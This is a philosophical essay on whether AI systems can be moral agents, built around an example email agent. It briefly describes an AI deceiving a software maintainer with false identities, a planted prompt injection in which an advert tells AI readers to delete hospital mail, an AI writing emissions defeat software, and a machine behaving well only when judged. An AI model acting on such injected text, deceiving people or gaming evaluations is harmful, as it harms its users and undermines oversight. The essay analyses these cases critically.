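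Human beings also live under standards they didn't set, such as speed limits. But a driver can understand why a limit is there, argue that it is too high outside a school, and drive more slowly than it requires. We would think less of her if all she ever did for other people's safety was keep just under the limit.

Any tolerance above zero also seems wrong for deliberate harm. A hospital may have to accept that its nurses will give a patient the wrong dose by mistake, say once in 10,000 times. It would not accept a nurse who does so on purpose at the same rate, although the threshold function returns the same value for both. The two cases differ in the nurse's state of mind, which Floridi and Sanders leave out. They could add an observable for intention and set its tolerance at zero, but this would require access to intentions, which they argue nobody can guarantee.

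## Johnson's argument that computers are moral entities but not moral agents

Floridi and Sanders leave intentions out of moral agency because nobody can observe them. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson thinks that one kind of intention separates people from computers. In *Computer systems* she argues that an action requires an *intending to act*, that such an intending arises from freedom, and that no computer has such an intending. She still considers computers moral entities, and rejects what she sees as both sides' assumption that a computer must either be a moral agent or lie outside morality altogether.

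### Things that people make

Her argument relies on two distinctions. The first is between natural things and things that people make. She admits that the line can blur. A stick on the ground is natural, but it is also a tool when a tribesman throws it at an animal, and a genetically modified crop is partly an organism and partly a product. She keeps the distinction because without it we couldn't tell the effects of human choices from everything else, and there would be no point in asking questions such as whether people should slow global warming.

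Her second distinction is between an *artefact*, the physical object, and a *technology*, the object together with the knowledge, habits and institutions around it. Scholars call this combination a *socio-technical system*. Unlike most people, Johnson thinks of the machine as the abstract part, because to see a computer as a separate thing we have to ignore the people who build it, sell it and give its output a meaning. Anna's email filter, considered only as a table of word scores, is an abstraction in this sense. The full technology includes the company that sells the filter and Anna's habit of never checking what it has deleted.

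Johnson therefore disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about levels of abstraction. They allow any level that suits some purpose. Johnson replies that a level is irrelevant to the debate about moral agency if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. By that standard, the security camera that records H killing a patient and W curing her leaves out too much, because it doesn't show who put W on the ward.

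Johnson is right to include people in the description if we want to know why a harm happened. But including them does not by itself stop the machine from being an agent. If we describe a bank and include the directors who hired the cashier, trained her and wrote her rules, the cashier is still an agent. To show that W differs from the cashier, Johnson needs an argument about what goes on inside them.

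### Five conditions for an action

She finds one in action theory, the branch of philosophy that asks how doing something differs from having something happen to you. Borrowing from earlier work with the philosopher Thomas Powers, she lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action, and so to be open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and other states that are about something. One of these is an intending to act.
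2. There is an outward event, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

According to *Computer systems*, computers easily meet the second to fifth conditions. Changes inside a computer cause outward events, such as new pixels on a screen or a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and these can help or harm people. Johnson argues that a computer's states can count as internal even though they are all physical, since brain states are physical too and we still call them internal. Anna's old filter also meets these four conditions, because its stored scores caused it to delete the hospital's message and she missed her scan.

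On the remaining condition, the first, Johnson denies that computers have mental states, but she thinks other writers have concentrated too much on mental states in general and too little on intending. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want her to stop and can see a gun. John picks up the gun and shoots her, but Jack doesn't act. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. Johnson concedes that this makes human action somewhat mysterious, but she believes that morality makes sense only because of this mysterious element.

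Johnson's example shows that someone can want something and know how to get it without intending to do it. Plenty of people want to leave their jobs, know how to resign and never decide to. But the example doesn't show that freedom makes the difference. Jack may be more timid than John, and his character would then explain why he held back. If Johnson rules this out by making the two men alike in every respect, then nothing about John explains why he fired, and it is hard to see why we should blame him rather than call him unlucky.

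We can reproduce the example almost exactly with language-model agents. Suppose an engineer copies Anna's agent, including its context and memory, and runs both copies on the hospital's message. One copy may sample a token that leads it to delete the message, and the other a token that leads it to keep the message, although their states were identical until then. This wouldn't show that the first copy acted freely, since the sampling routine merely picked a different random number. So reaching a different outcome from the same beliefs and desires is not enough for freedom. John must have had something more, and Johnson says little about it except that it is mysterious.

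### The landmine and the worm

Although computers lack intendings, Johnson believes that they have *intentionality*, meaning that they are directed at something. Designers build an artefact to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and it remains "poised to behave" in that way after they have finished with it. A search engine is poised to turn words into a list of pages, even though its programmers did not specify the list for every query. A stick also responds to input, since it will hit a rock if someone swings it. But unlike a search engine, it has no designer who chose how it responds and could have chosen differently.

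Whenever a computer does something, there is a *triad* of intentionality: the designer's, the user's and the computer's own. Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child who steps on it many years later. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, and nobody but the child did anything that day to set it off. Johnson argues that the explosion still differs from a rockfall because people made it automatic. They designed the mine to explode under any pressure above a certain level, and they chose where to put it. The mine is not morally neutral, because it was built to kill whoever steps on it.

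She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and puts a worm in each one it finds. The program learns which method of entry works best on each kind of machine, so its designer and user eventually don't know exactly how it gets in. Johnson doesn't think this changes anything important, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to. The designer and user have taken a risk, and not knowing the details is part of that risk.

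This is a persuasive way to think about Anna's old filter. Her habits trained it, but a programmer chose to have it delete messages outright instead of keeping them in a folder for thirty days. That choice made a serious loss likely sooner or later, and someone who saw the filter as the source of the harm might never ask about it. Johnson thinks calling computers moral agents is dangerous because it separates their behaviour from the people behind them and encourages *technological determinism*, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and is out of human control. An article on agentic AI published by AIhub makes a similar argument, that mislabelling functional independence as moral agency lets people deflect responsibility.

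The worry is reasonable, but it is about the effects of calling computers moral agents. Computers could be moral agents even if calling them that had bad effects, so the worry cannot replace the argument about intending.

The triad also needs a clearer account of who the user is. In *Computer systems*, users activate an artefact by giving it input, which would make the child the landmine's user. Johnson presumably means whoever deploys the artefact, but with language-model agents that leaves out others whose input can direct what the agent does. Suppose the pharmacy hides an instruction in its advertisement for any AI system that reads it to delete mail from hospitals, and Anna's agent does so. The pharmacy's intentions then explain the deletion better than Anna's do, although the pharmacy neither designed nor deployed the agent.

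### From "no way of knowing" to "never"

Some philosophers think unpredictable machines, such as neural networks, might be free in the way people are. Johnson replies that we have "no way of knowing" whether a computer's nondeterminism is like ours in the morally relevant respect, since people and computers are embodied differently. Yet she concludes that computers "can never be" moral agents.

This doesn't show that computers are not moral agents. If we cannot know whether the two kinds of nondeterminism are alike, they may be alike. The most that follows is that nobody is entitled to say that a computer is a moral agent. Declining to say so might be a sensible policy, just as it is sensible not to eat a mushroom one can't identify, even though it may be safe to eat.

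Johnson could close the gap by defining an intending as something only human beings have, but her conclusion would then be true merely by definition. Her claim that computers can never be "autonomous, independent" moral agents suggests a better option. Perhaps they can never be independent because people will always have made them and put them to use. Johnson does argue for this, and her argument doesn't depend on any view about nondeterminism. But it makes the first condition unnecessary, and her conclusion then depends on whether having been made by others rules out agency.

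Johnson's former co-author Powers uses the same framework to reach the opposite conclusion. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) argues that computers could become moral agents by acting on intentional states of their own, and that they would not need to be conscious. He can think of no evidence that could show that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it. This argument for machine agency is no better than Johnson's argument against it, since both start from something we don't know.

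Powers has a good reply to the objection that computers are not agents because no reasons can be found in their circuits. If neuroscientists scanned the brain of a man who had behaved strangely and showed him the images, they would not be showing him his reasons, which consist of beliefs, desires and plans. Failing to find reasons among a computer's electrical states is therefore weak evidence that it has none. This reply answers one objection to machine agency but does not show that any machine is an agent, and Powers himself expects machines to act for moral reasons only at some point in the future.

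Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, criticises Johnson's idea of freedom instead. He argues that she presupposes *libertarianism* about free will, the controversial view that people choose freely and could not do so if earlier causes determined everything they did. *Compatibilists* hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it, for instance because the person acted for their own reasons and without coercion. Tollon would prefer an account of autonomy without such metaphysical commitments, and one of his suggestions is the ability to act according to one's aims.

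Tollon seems to read Johnson correctly, since Johnson makes morality depend on the nondeterministic side of human action. If the compatibilists are right, people can still meet her five conditions, because they still form intendings that cause what they do, but her reason for excluding machines fails. Suppose John's intending is free because it came from his reasons and would have changed if they had. Freedom then depends on how one state is connected to others, and a computer's states might be connected in the same way. We would have to examine particular systems to find out.

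A compatibilist could still agree with Johnson by adding a condition about where a person's desires came from. If a hypnotist makes a woman want to give away her savings, many people would say she isn't giving them away freely, even though she is doing what she wants. Johnson could argue that a computer is always in this woman's position, because other people chose its goals.

### Parents and programmers

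Powers answers this kind of argument by comparing computers with children. Parents supply a child's DNA and much of its upbringing, yet the child ends up with reasons of its own. He expects that future computers will never operate independently of their blueprint, but suspects that the blueprint will not entirely determine what they do.

Johnson's own remarks on biotechnology make it awkward for her to reply that parents don't design their children. She holds that a bioengineer who manipulates cells and a tribesman who throws a stick are in some sense doing the same kind of thing, since both manipulate nature for a human end. If doctors edit a gene in an embryo to prevent an inherited disease, the girl who is born is partly a product of human design, and nobody would think her any less of a moral agent. Being designed therefore doesn't by itself rule out agency.

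Continuing control may matter more. Parents have lost most of their control over a child by the time she is twenty, whereas the company behind Anna's agent can still change its standing instructions or train the model to behave differently. Tollon, drawing on work by Richard Alterman, points out that developers alternate between preparing a system and running it, so its intelligence is a joint product of people and machine. He takes this as a reason to stop calling such systems autonomous. It also supports Johnson's view that people remain involved in whatever a computer does.

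But control can pass to others or lapse. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer retrain every copy, and someone who leaves a copy running on a server and forgets about it may not control it either. Human control is a good reason to doubt that present systems are independent of people, but not a reason to think that they never could be.

### A plan to delete fourteen messages

Anna's language-model agent meets conditions two to five as easily as her filter did. The first condition is harder to meet, but the agent has a stronger case than a filter with a table of word scores. It can state reasons and write plans, and its network may contain representations of its goals.

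Stated reasons are the weakest evidence of an intending. Suppose Anna asks why the hospital's message is gone, and the agent answers that the message looked like an advertisement. The agent gave this answer after deleting the message, so the answer can't be the cause that condition three requires. It might accurately describe the cause, or it might be only a plausible guess, like the reasons people make up after the fact.

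A plan is a better candidate because it comes first. Before acting, the agent may write that it will delete fourteen messages from the pharmacy and then check whether Anna has ever replied to the other senders. This text becomes part of its context. Let *c* be the context without the plan, *k* the plan and *a* the deletion of those messages. If the plan contributes to the deletion, then

p_w(a | c, k) > p_w(a | c)

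where *w* is the model's weights, as before. An engineer can test this by removing the plan, or by changing "delete" to "archive", and running the agent again. A plan that passes the test is about a future action and helps to bring it about. Powers notes that the philosopher Michael Bratman includes intending under planning, and by that standard the agent's plan has a reasonable claim to be an intending. The claim is weaker if the agent often writes plans and then ignores them.

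Researchers might also find a pattern of activity inside the network that represents the goal of a clean mailbox, and show that suppressing it stops the deletions. Such a pattern would be closer to what action theorists mean by a mental state, since the agent would have it whether or not it wrote anything down. But Perrier and Bennett's doubts about identifying agency in a model's internal activity apply here too.

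This would probably not persuade Johnson. In *Computer systems* she treats talk of a computer's mental states as metaphor, and she objects to inferring that a computer has thoughts because it models thought. The evidence above shows at most that some state of the agent functions as an intending, but she also requires an intending to come from freedom. Greater capability would make no difference, because she doesn't think *efficacy*, her term for the power to produce effects, is enough for moral agency. An agent that can work for a week without help has more efficacy, but she grants that landmines have efficacy too and doesn't count them as moral agents.

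No new model could therefore refute Johnson's position. But if no test can distinguish an intending from a state that does the same job, then no test can show that John has an intending either. We assume he has one because he is built as we are. That is a good reason to be more confident about John than about Anna's agent, but it doesn't show that an artificial system can never have an intending.

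### Lawyers, traffic lights and Volkswagen

In later work, Johnson writes less about freedom and more about the people who use computers. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computer agents to lawyers and stockbrokers. Philosophers usually think of a moral agent as someone who pursues her own interests within the limits of morality, whereas a *surrogate agent* pursues a client's interests within the limits of a role. If a stockbroker falls below a certain standard of diligence, the client can sue. Johnson and Powers suggest developing similar standards for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts the agents into operation.

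The comparison fits Anna's language-model agent well because the agent acts for her on information she has given it. Johnson and Powers observe that human surrogates are often responsible for gathering and updating the information they need, whereas a program's responsibility for this seems to depend on the program and the person it serves. Anna's agent can open a message it is unsure about or ask her about it, so a reasonable standard would require it to do one or the other before permanently deleting anything.

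The comparison fails when a surrogate should refuse an instruction. If a client tells a lawyer to hide evidence, we expect the lawyer to refuse and blame her if she doesn't, because she is a moral agent as well as a surrogate. If Anna's agent is only a surrogate, then a standard of diligence for it is a standard for the people who make, sell and use it.

Powers reports that Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, reject the "untethering" of computers from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them. Tollon describes another of their arguments, which distinguishes scientific models from operational ones. A scientific model has to match the world, but an operational model only has to produce the results people want. A trading program has to make money, but it need not think about shares as a broker does. Performing the same function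 as a person therefore doesn't make a machine morally equivalent to that person. For example, a traffic light isn't morally equivalent to a police officer, although both can direct traffic.

This is clearly true of traffic lights, though partly because they can do so little. An officer can wave an ambulance through or notice a child about to run into the road, and a machine that could do both would be a less obvious case. Language models are also hard to place in this scheme. Developers first train them to predict what people have written, which is a little like testing a scientific model. They then reward outputs that people find useful. Their training makes them less purely operational than a trading program, though it doesn't show that they think as people do.

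Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, apply the triad to the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a *defeat device*, software that detected an emissions test and turned on the pollution controls only during the test. In ordinary driving, emissions rose to up to 40 times the legal limit. The software had *causal agency*, because it helped cause the fraud, but only people had *intentional agency*, the capacity to act on intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute *triadic agency* to users, designers and artefact together. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, so here the users are Volkswagen's top managers, not the people who drive the cars.

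They then imagine that the managers replace their engineers with an advanced AI, which writes a defeat device when told to pass the test without making the car more expensive. In a more remote scenario, a superintelligence sets its own goals and carries them out without human help.

| Case | User | Designer | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud of 2015 | top managers | engineers | the defeat device |
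| The imagined fraud | top managers | an advanced AI | the defeat device |
| Building that AI | top managers | software engineers | the tools used to build it |
| Superintelligence | the AI | the AI | the AI |

In the imagined fraud, the AI can be neither malicious nor negligent, because it has only causal agency. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore look at how people came to build it, and ask whether the managers or the software engineers considered that it might find an illegal solution. With the superintelligence, they would go back through as many triads as it took to reach human beings. The second row no longer seems very futuristic, since language-model agents now write software on request.

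Johnson and Verdicchio do not repeat the claim that computers can never be moral agents. They consider it highly speculative that AI might come to have intentions, but they admit they have no decisive evidence against *computationalism*, the view that something computational could be the same as a human mental state. Verdicchio's (2025) *Editors' Introduction* to a volume on Johnson's work calls humans "the only (for now) full-fledged moral agents". Johnson did not write those words, but "for now" is hard to reconcile with the 2006 paper.

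The basis for holding only humans responsible has also changed. In 2006 it was freedom. In 2018 Johnson and Verdicchio describe responsibility as a way of motivating people to behave well, and deny that it has "some mysterious metaphysical meaning". This avoids Tollon's objection but creates a new difficulty. In the imagined fraud, they hold the managers responsible because only the managers have intentional agency. But they also say responsibility will lead back to humans even if some future AI has intentional agency. If intentional agency is what makes the managers responsible, such an AI should be responsible too, perhaps alongside its makers. If holding the AI responsible would change its behavior, the motivational account gives no reason to exempt it.

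Johnson and Verdicchio (2023), in *Ethical AI is Not about AI*, return to the distinction between an artefact and a socio-technical system. An algorithm can distribute a job advertisement equally among demographic groups, but whether this is fair also depends on what the groups are and how many likely qualified people have internet access. They conclude that only the wider system, not the AI artefact on its own, can be ethical or unethical. In 2006 Johnson had argued that computers belong to the moral world because of "what they are and do", not only because of their effects. The two claims are compatible if what a computer is depends on the people around it, as she has always maintained. But then "moral entity" is a slightly misleading name for the computer, since its moral character comes from the whole system.

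### Speed bumps and potholes

In a 2004 workshop paper that Brey discusses, Johnson and Powers called artefacts agents for practical reasons, to draw attention to the moral importance of design. They counted a speed bump as a moral agent but not a pothole, because although both slow cars down, only the speed bump was designed to. They held people, chiefly the designers, responsible for what an artefact does. In 2006 Johnson kept most of this view but no longer called artefacts moral agents.

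Brey objects that a speed bump doesn't have intentional states. The designers and traffic controllers intend cars to slow down, and they use the bump to achieve this. The same objection applies to the triad, because the computer's "own" intentionality seems to be only the purpose that people built it for. Johnson could concede this without losing much, because we can criticise the design of a landmine without supposing that the mine has any intentionality of its own.

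Brey's term, *moral factor*, also covers natural objects, which Johnson does not count as moral entities. Brey classifies moral factors as positive or negative with respect to a moral principle, and as intentional or accidental. For safe driving, a speed bump is positive and intentional, and a pothole that makes drivers slow down is positive and accidental. Oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is negative and intentional.

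This classification separates two cases that Johnson's triad treats alike. The landmine that killed the child worked as its designers intended, exploding under anyone's weight. Anna's filter was supposed to remove junk, and nobody intended it to remove mail from a hospital, so it was an accidental factor in her missing the scan. The difference affects what people should do next. A better design might prevent the filter's mistake, but the main trouble with the landmine is that people wanted such a device.

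Brey still reserves a special place for human beings. He notes that we can argue with a driver about her speed, but can change what a speed bump does only by rebuilding or removing it. Anna's language-model agent falls between the two. She can take away its permission to delete messages, much like removing the bump. She can also explain in ordinary English why hospital mail matters, and it may save a note and handle the next message differently. It is debatable whether this is reasoning with the agent or only another way of adjusting it. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for future systems that can deliberate about right and wrong but are not fully responsible for what they do. Johnson has no comparable category, even though she thinks computers are closer to being moral agents than natural objects are.

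## Degrees of moral agency: Moor, Wallach and Allen, and Sullins

Brey was not the first to want a category somewhere between a speed bump and a driver. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor proposed four grades of ethical agent, which he later explained to a general audience in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*:

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robots that replaced child camel jockeys in Qatar.
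- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are near the ground.
- An *explicit ethical agent* identifies ethical information in many kinds of situation and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting, belong here.
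- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult human beings are the main example.

Machines in the lower grades can be unethical as well as ethical. A computer that a virus has caused to send spam is an implicit *unethical* agent, with a built-in vice. Moor also imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It does good until the end of 1999 and harm afterwards, although its code stays the same.

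Anna's old filter was an ethical impact agent. If its programmer had made it keep deleted mail for thirty days, it would also have been an implicit ethical agent, since a machine can be of more than one kind. The four grades use different criteria, so they aren't points on a single scale. The second depends on what designers took into account, the third on what the machine represents, and the fourth on features such as consciousness, which may or may not be necessary for moral agency.

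The lowest grade is also much wider than Floridi and Sanders's class of moral agents, because it includes things that don't adapt, such as a watch. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, note that it includes a kettle that can burn your hand, and that calling a kettle an "agent" makes little sense. They keep the term *artificial moral agent* for the top two grades. They also divide explicit agents into those that handle one domain, such as medical ethics, and those that can handle moral problems in general.

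### What it takes to represent ethics

Moor describes explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. A cash machine gives you the right money because its code makes it do so, whereas an honest cashier does it because keeping some of the money would be theft.

This distinction is hard to apply to computers. Formosa and Ryan imagine a driverless car that is about to crash. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because that will maximise happiness, which is the right thing to do. They consider it a very simple explicit agent. But the car may contain only two head counts and a rule to pick the smaller. Another manufacturer could install the same rule to reduce its compensation payments. It would be strange if only the first car represented ethics when both run the same code.

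A language model works with far more than two numbers. It can relate harm to consent, or a promise to an excuse, and apply these ideas to new cases. Learning them from text doesn't count against it, since Moor allows that a machine might acquire ethical insight through the training of a neural network. Formosa and Ryan likewise think a network trained on ethical data could be an explicit agent, because it can adjust to new situations.

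Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, calls an approach *top-down* if designers start from rules or theories, and *bottom-up* if the system learns from rewards for good behaviour. He expected moral machines to need both. Some developers train language models on written principles as well as on ordinary text and people's ratings, which makes those models hybrids of this kind.

Does such a model represent ethics, or does it only reproduce talk about ethics? Suppose that Anna's agent has learned the principle that one should not destroy what somebody may need and cannot replace. We might observe any of three things:

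1. It can state the principle and explain it.
2. What it does conforms to the principle.
3. What it does depends on the principle, even in cases unlike those in its training.

The first two observations prove little, since a printed code of ethics contains principles and a cash machine conforms to one. The third is much closer to acting from ethics. To test for it, an engineer could train two copies of the model on slightly different principles, one protecting anything irreplaceable and the other protecting anything sent by a person rather than a company. Both copies would then get an unfamiliar job, such as thinning out Anna's photographs. If each copy treats the photographs as its own principle requires, the principle is guiding what it does. This wouldn't show that either copy cares about Anna, but Moor's third grade doesn't require that.

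A model's statements about right and wrong can differ from its behavior, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5. People break their own principles too, but we would conclude that they were just repeating words only if those principles never affected what they did. So a language-model agent can be an explicit agent in one kind of situation and not in another, and each kind of situation needs its own test.

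Moor himself recommended a different test, which was to ask a robot to justify its decisions. He thought this was the most credible way to judge its ethical competence, because people disagree about the right answers. Justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would be inductive evidence of competence. This was sensible in 2009, when a machine that could argue well about ethics would have needed some procedure for working out ethical answers. But a language model has learned from an enormous number of justifications and can usually produce a decent one for either side of a question. Its justifications may still be worth considering, but they are poor evidence of why it acted.

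### Power and sensitivity

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen used two dimensions instead of a single list of grades. Yale Scientific, in an account of Wallach's work, describes the dimensions as *autonomy*, or what a technology has the power to do, and *ethical sensitivity*, or which inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of each.

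At the low end of both dimensions, machines have only *operational morality*. Their designers foresee the situations the machines will face and program the responses, so the moral significance of what the machines do lies with people. The designers of a simple robot caregiver, for example, can decide in advance what it should do if a patient refuses her medicine. A machine with more autonomy and sensitivity may have *functional morality*, the ability to make moral judgements without direct instructions from humans. Full moral agency is at the high end of both dimensions.

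Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, writes that machines will need functional morality once designers can no longer predict what they will do with new inputs. But a machine can need functional morality without having it, as an example in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) shows. Allen drove from Texas to California and found that his credit card no longer worked when he tried to buy fuel. The card company's computer had flagged his account because of a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there. An employee listened to his explanation and removed the flag. The computer's designers could not foresee every honest customer it would block, and the computer had no way of taking such a customer's situation into account. Anna's old filter had the same limitation. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* gives a better definition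 of functional morality, as a capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges.

Anna's language-model agent is fairly sensitive in this sense. It can gather from the hospital's message that her scan has moved and that she will miss it if she doesn't see the message. Its autonomy depends on what she lets it do. It has very little if it can only suggest which messages to delete, and much more if she lets it delete them, even though the model is the same.

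The two dimensions are more informative than Moor's list here because they distinguish a sensitive adviser with no power from a powerful system with no sensitivity, and the second is more worrying. Power can also grow without anyone granting it. *From Asimov's laws* predicts that people will come to rely on ethical decision aids as if they were autonomous decision-makers, partly because a doctor who ignores a machine's advice may have to explain herself in court. If Anna starts accepting all her agent's suggestions without reading them, the agent is in effect deciding what to delete.

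Neither dimension marks where functional morality ends and full moral agency begins. Allen and colleagues deliberately leave that question for later. They describe the engineering problem as getting artificial agents to "act as if they were moral agents", and they say they disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind.

### The robot nurse

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, is bolder. He holds that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person, and he gives three requirements:

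- *Autonomy*: no other agent directly controls the robot. Remotely operated machines such as the Mars rovers fail this.
- *Intention*: we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some predisposition to do good or harm.
- *Responsibility*: we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

Sullins thinks a robot's intentions and beliefs don't have to be real, as long as we need to ascribe them to it. His example is a robot nurse that understands its part in the health system's responsibility to a patient. He admits that nobody could yet build one, but thinks that even the modest robots of his day were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

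Sullins defends this against Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, representing a good action, or to drop it, representing a bad one. Bringsjord argued that PERI was not a moral agent because its program determined what it did, and that adding a random element would not make its choice free. Sullins replies that culture and education program people too, so by this argument we are not moral agents either. That is a fair reply to the demand for an undetermined will, but PERI still fails Sullins's own second requirement, because we can explain what it does completely by reading its program.

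Much depends on what "only" means in these requirements. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall an animation by Heider and Simmel in which a few geometric shapes move about. People who watch it describe pursuit, fear and escape, and may find it difficult to describe the film in any other way, but the shapes are not afraid. Freire and colleagues think that language produces a similar effect, which they call *linguistic pareidolia*: we perceive a mind behind fluent text much as we see a face in a cloud. "Only" in Sullins's requirements would therefore have to mean that no other practicable explanation predicts the behaviour as well, and not just that a description comes naturally to us. The shapes fail that test, because an animator produced their movements. Language-model agents may pass it, since nobody can predict their behaviour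 by working through the model's calculations.

While Anna is asleep, her agent is autonomous in Sullins's sense. If she approves each deletion, it temporarily behaves like a remotely operated machine. To test for responsibility, suppose she tells it to delete everything more than a month old, and it finds an unopened letter with test results and asks her before deleting it. Her instruction doesn't explain this, but a duty to look after her interests would. A simple habit, learned in training, of asking before deleting anything with an attachment would also explain it. To rule that out, we would need to see the agent protect her interests in many situations that have little else in common.

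If Sullins's third requirement demands behaviour that shows a sense of responsibility, a machine that treats people badly enough would, strangely, not count as a moral agent. Mythos 5 used false identities on a software maintainer, which is hard to explain without ascribing an intention to deceive, but it showed no sense of any responsibility to the maintainer. Sullins also asks whether the robot is "in a position of responsibility", and a nurse is in such a position even when she neglects her patients. On that reading, however, a robot would meet the requirement merely because somebody gave it the job. He probably needs something in between, such as the ability to recognise a duty, whether or not the robot fulfils it.

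Sullins believes that robots which meet all three requirements will have moral rights as well as responsibilities. Moor, by contrast, holds that anything short of a full ethical agent has no rights and that we may repair or reprogram it. Moor seems right, at least as far as Sullins's argument goes. Merely apparent beliefs can be enough to predict what a robot will do, but they are weak grounds for claiming that we could wrong it.

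### Tests of moral competence

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested adapting Turing's test of intelligence to morality. In a *moral Turing test*, a judge discusses moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. They also considered a version that shifts attention from talk to conduct, in which the judge gets paired descriptions of a person's and a machine's morally significant actions, with all identifying details removed.

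The known weakness of both versions is that a machine can fail by being too good. If it is always patient and never lies to get out of trouble, the judge will soon recognise it as the machine. They therefore proposed a *comparative* test, in which the judge says whether either of the two is less moral, and the machine passes unless the judge picks it.

Researchers have since run both kinds of test on GPT-4, using written moral evaluations. A representative sample of 299 American adults compared evaluations by people and by the model without knowing their source, and rated the model's as better on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they were then asked which evaluations came from a computer, they did significantly better than chance. GPT-4 thus passed the comparative test but failed the original one, much as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared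 a good machine might.

This is quite strong evidence that the model writes moral evaluations people admire, but much weaker evidence of what an agent will do with a mailbox. People also preferred the model's text to that of ordinary members of the public, though a model can write a better paragraph than most people without being a good judge of what to do.

Using descriptions of actions would help, but it would not catch rare, serious failures. Suppose an agent does something badly wrong in 1% of cases and behaves impeccably in the rest. A judge who looks at 20 randomly chosen cases has a 0.99²⁰ chance, about 82%, of seeing nothing wrong. The judge may well rate the agent above a human assistant who is often a little careless, though Anna might reasonably prefer the assistant. A machine could also learn to impress judges without behaving any better when they are not looking. The test still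 has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

Social judgement is easier to score when experts have already rated the possible answers. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, cites a 2024 study in which Mittelstädt and colleagues gave people and chatbots *situational judgement tests*, where the test-taker reads about an awkward social situation and chooses the most suitable response. Claude, Copilot and You.com's assistant chose behaviour closer to the experts' ratings than the human participants did. An agent that answers Anna's mail would need this competence, but it is partly a matter of tact, which a con man can also have.

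### Ten criteria for the language-model era

Brophy argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents presupposed programs whose reasoning one could read, and so do not suit language models. He proposes ten others:

| Criterion | What the system must do | How Brophy would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | act within the range of ethically defensible human responses | moral dilemmas, judged by people |
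| Context sensitivity | adjust to morally relevant social and cultural details | the same dilemmas, judged for appropriateness |
| Normative integrity | stay faithful to a defined set of values and resist bias | audits of training data, stress tests |
| Metaethical awareness | acknowledge reasonable disagreement and uncertainty | ambiguous questions |
| Systemic resilience | keep behaving well under attack or strain | attempts to trick it, heavy loads |
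| Trustworthiness | give people good grounds for relying on it | scores on other criteria, user surveys |
| Corrigibility | change reliably when people correct it | speed and success of corrections |
| Partial transparency | give useful insight into its decisions | clarity and usefulness of its explanations |
| Functional autonomy | do complex moral tasks without constant oversight | tasks finished without help |
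| Moral imagination | find sound responses to new problems and criticise flawed norms | unfamiliar scenarios, judged qualitatively |

The list covers much that the moral Turing test leaves out, especially resilience, but Brophy says good measurements for it are still at an early stage. To illustrate the list, he had ChatGPT-4o reason through dilemmas facing a driverless public bus. He thinks the model did impressively, though it only had to describe what the bus should do, which is much easier than driving it.

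Brophy wants to know whether a system behaves reliably enough for people to use it where its decisions matter morally. He does not claim that the ten criteria test for moral agency. He assumes that language models have none, and speaks of systems that *simulate* it. He answers the objection that this is "moral fakery" by saying that he would accept an actor who had no virtues but reliably did what a virtuous person would do.

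Showing that an agent behaves well "reliably" is difficult because nobody can test it in every situation. We have to guess how it will behave in the rest, and the guess depends partly on why it behaved well in the tests. An actor who plays a generous man may stop giving money away when the play ends. So even someone who cares only about good behaviour has a reason to ask whether an agent acts from its principles.

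Brophy's account of transparency makes that harder to find out. He accepts *sound confabulation*, an explanation that justifies a decision well but may not describe what caused it. He points out that people also often make up their reasons afterwards, and he thinks sound confabulations still help in finding faults. It is hard to see how they could if they misstate the cause. If Anna's agent deleted the hospital's message because it contained the word "clinic", a good argument about respecting her time will send her looking for the fault in the wrong place. Because people also do this, their explanations need care too.

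Corrigibility shows most clearly that the list describes a good product rather than a good agent. Brophy's example of moral imagination is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although everyone around him has taught him that doing so is wrong. Brophy hopes that a model trained only on the texts of that society could still see that Huck was right. But if its owners then corrected it, a fully corrigible model would learn to send Jim back. We may well want machines to be corrigible anyway, since a machine could resist correction for bad reasons. But we would hardly count it as moral progress in a person if whoever was in charge could retrain her so easily.

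## Consciousness, understanding and free choice as requirements

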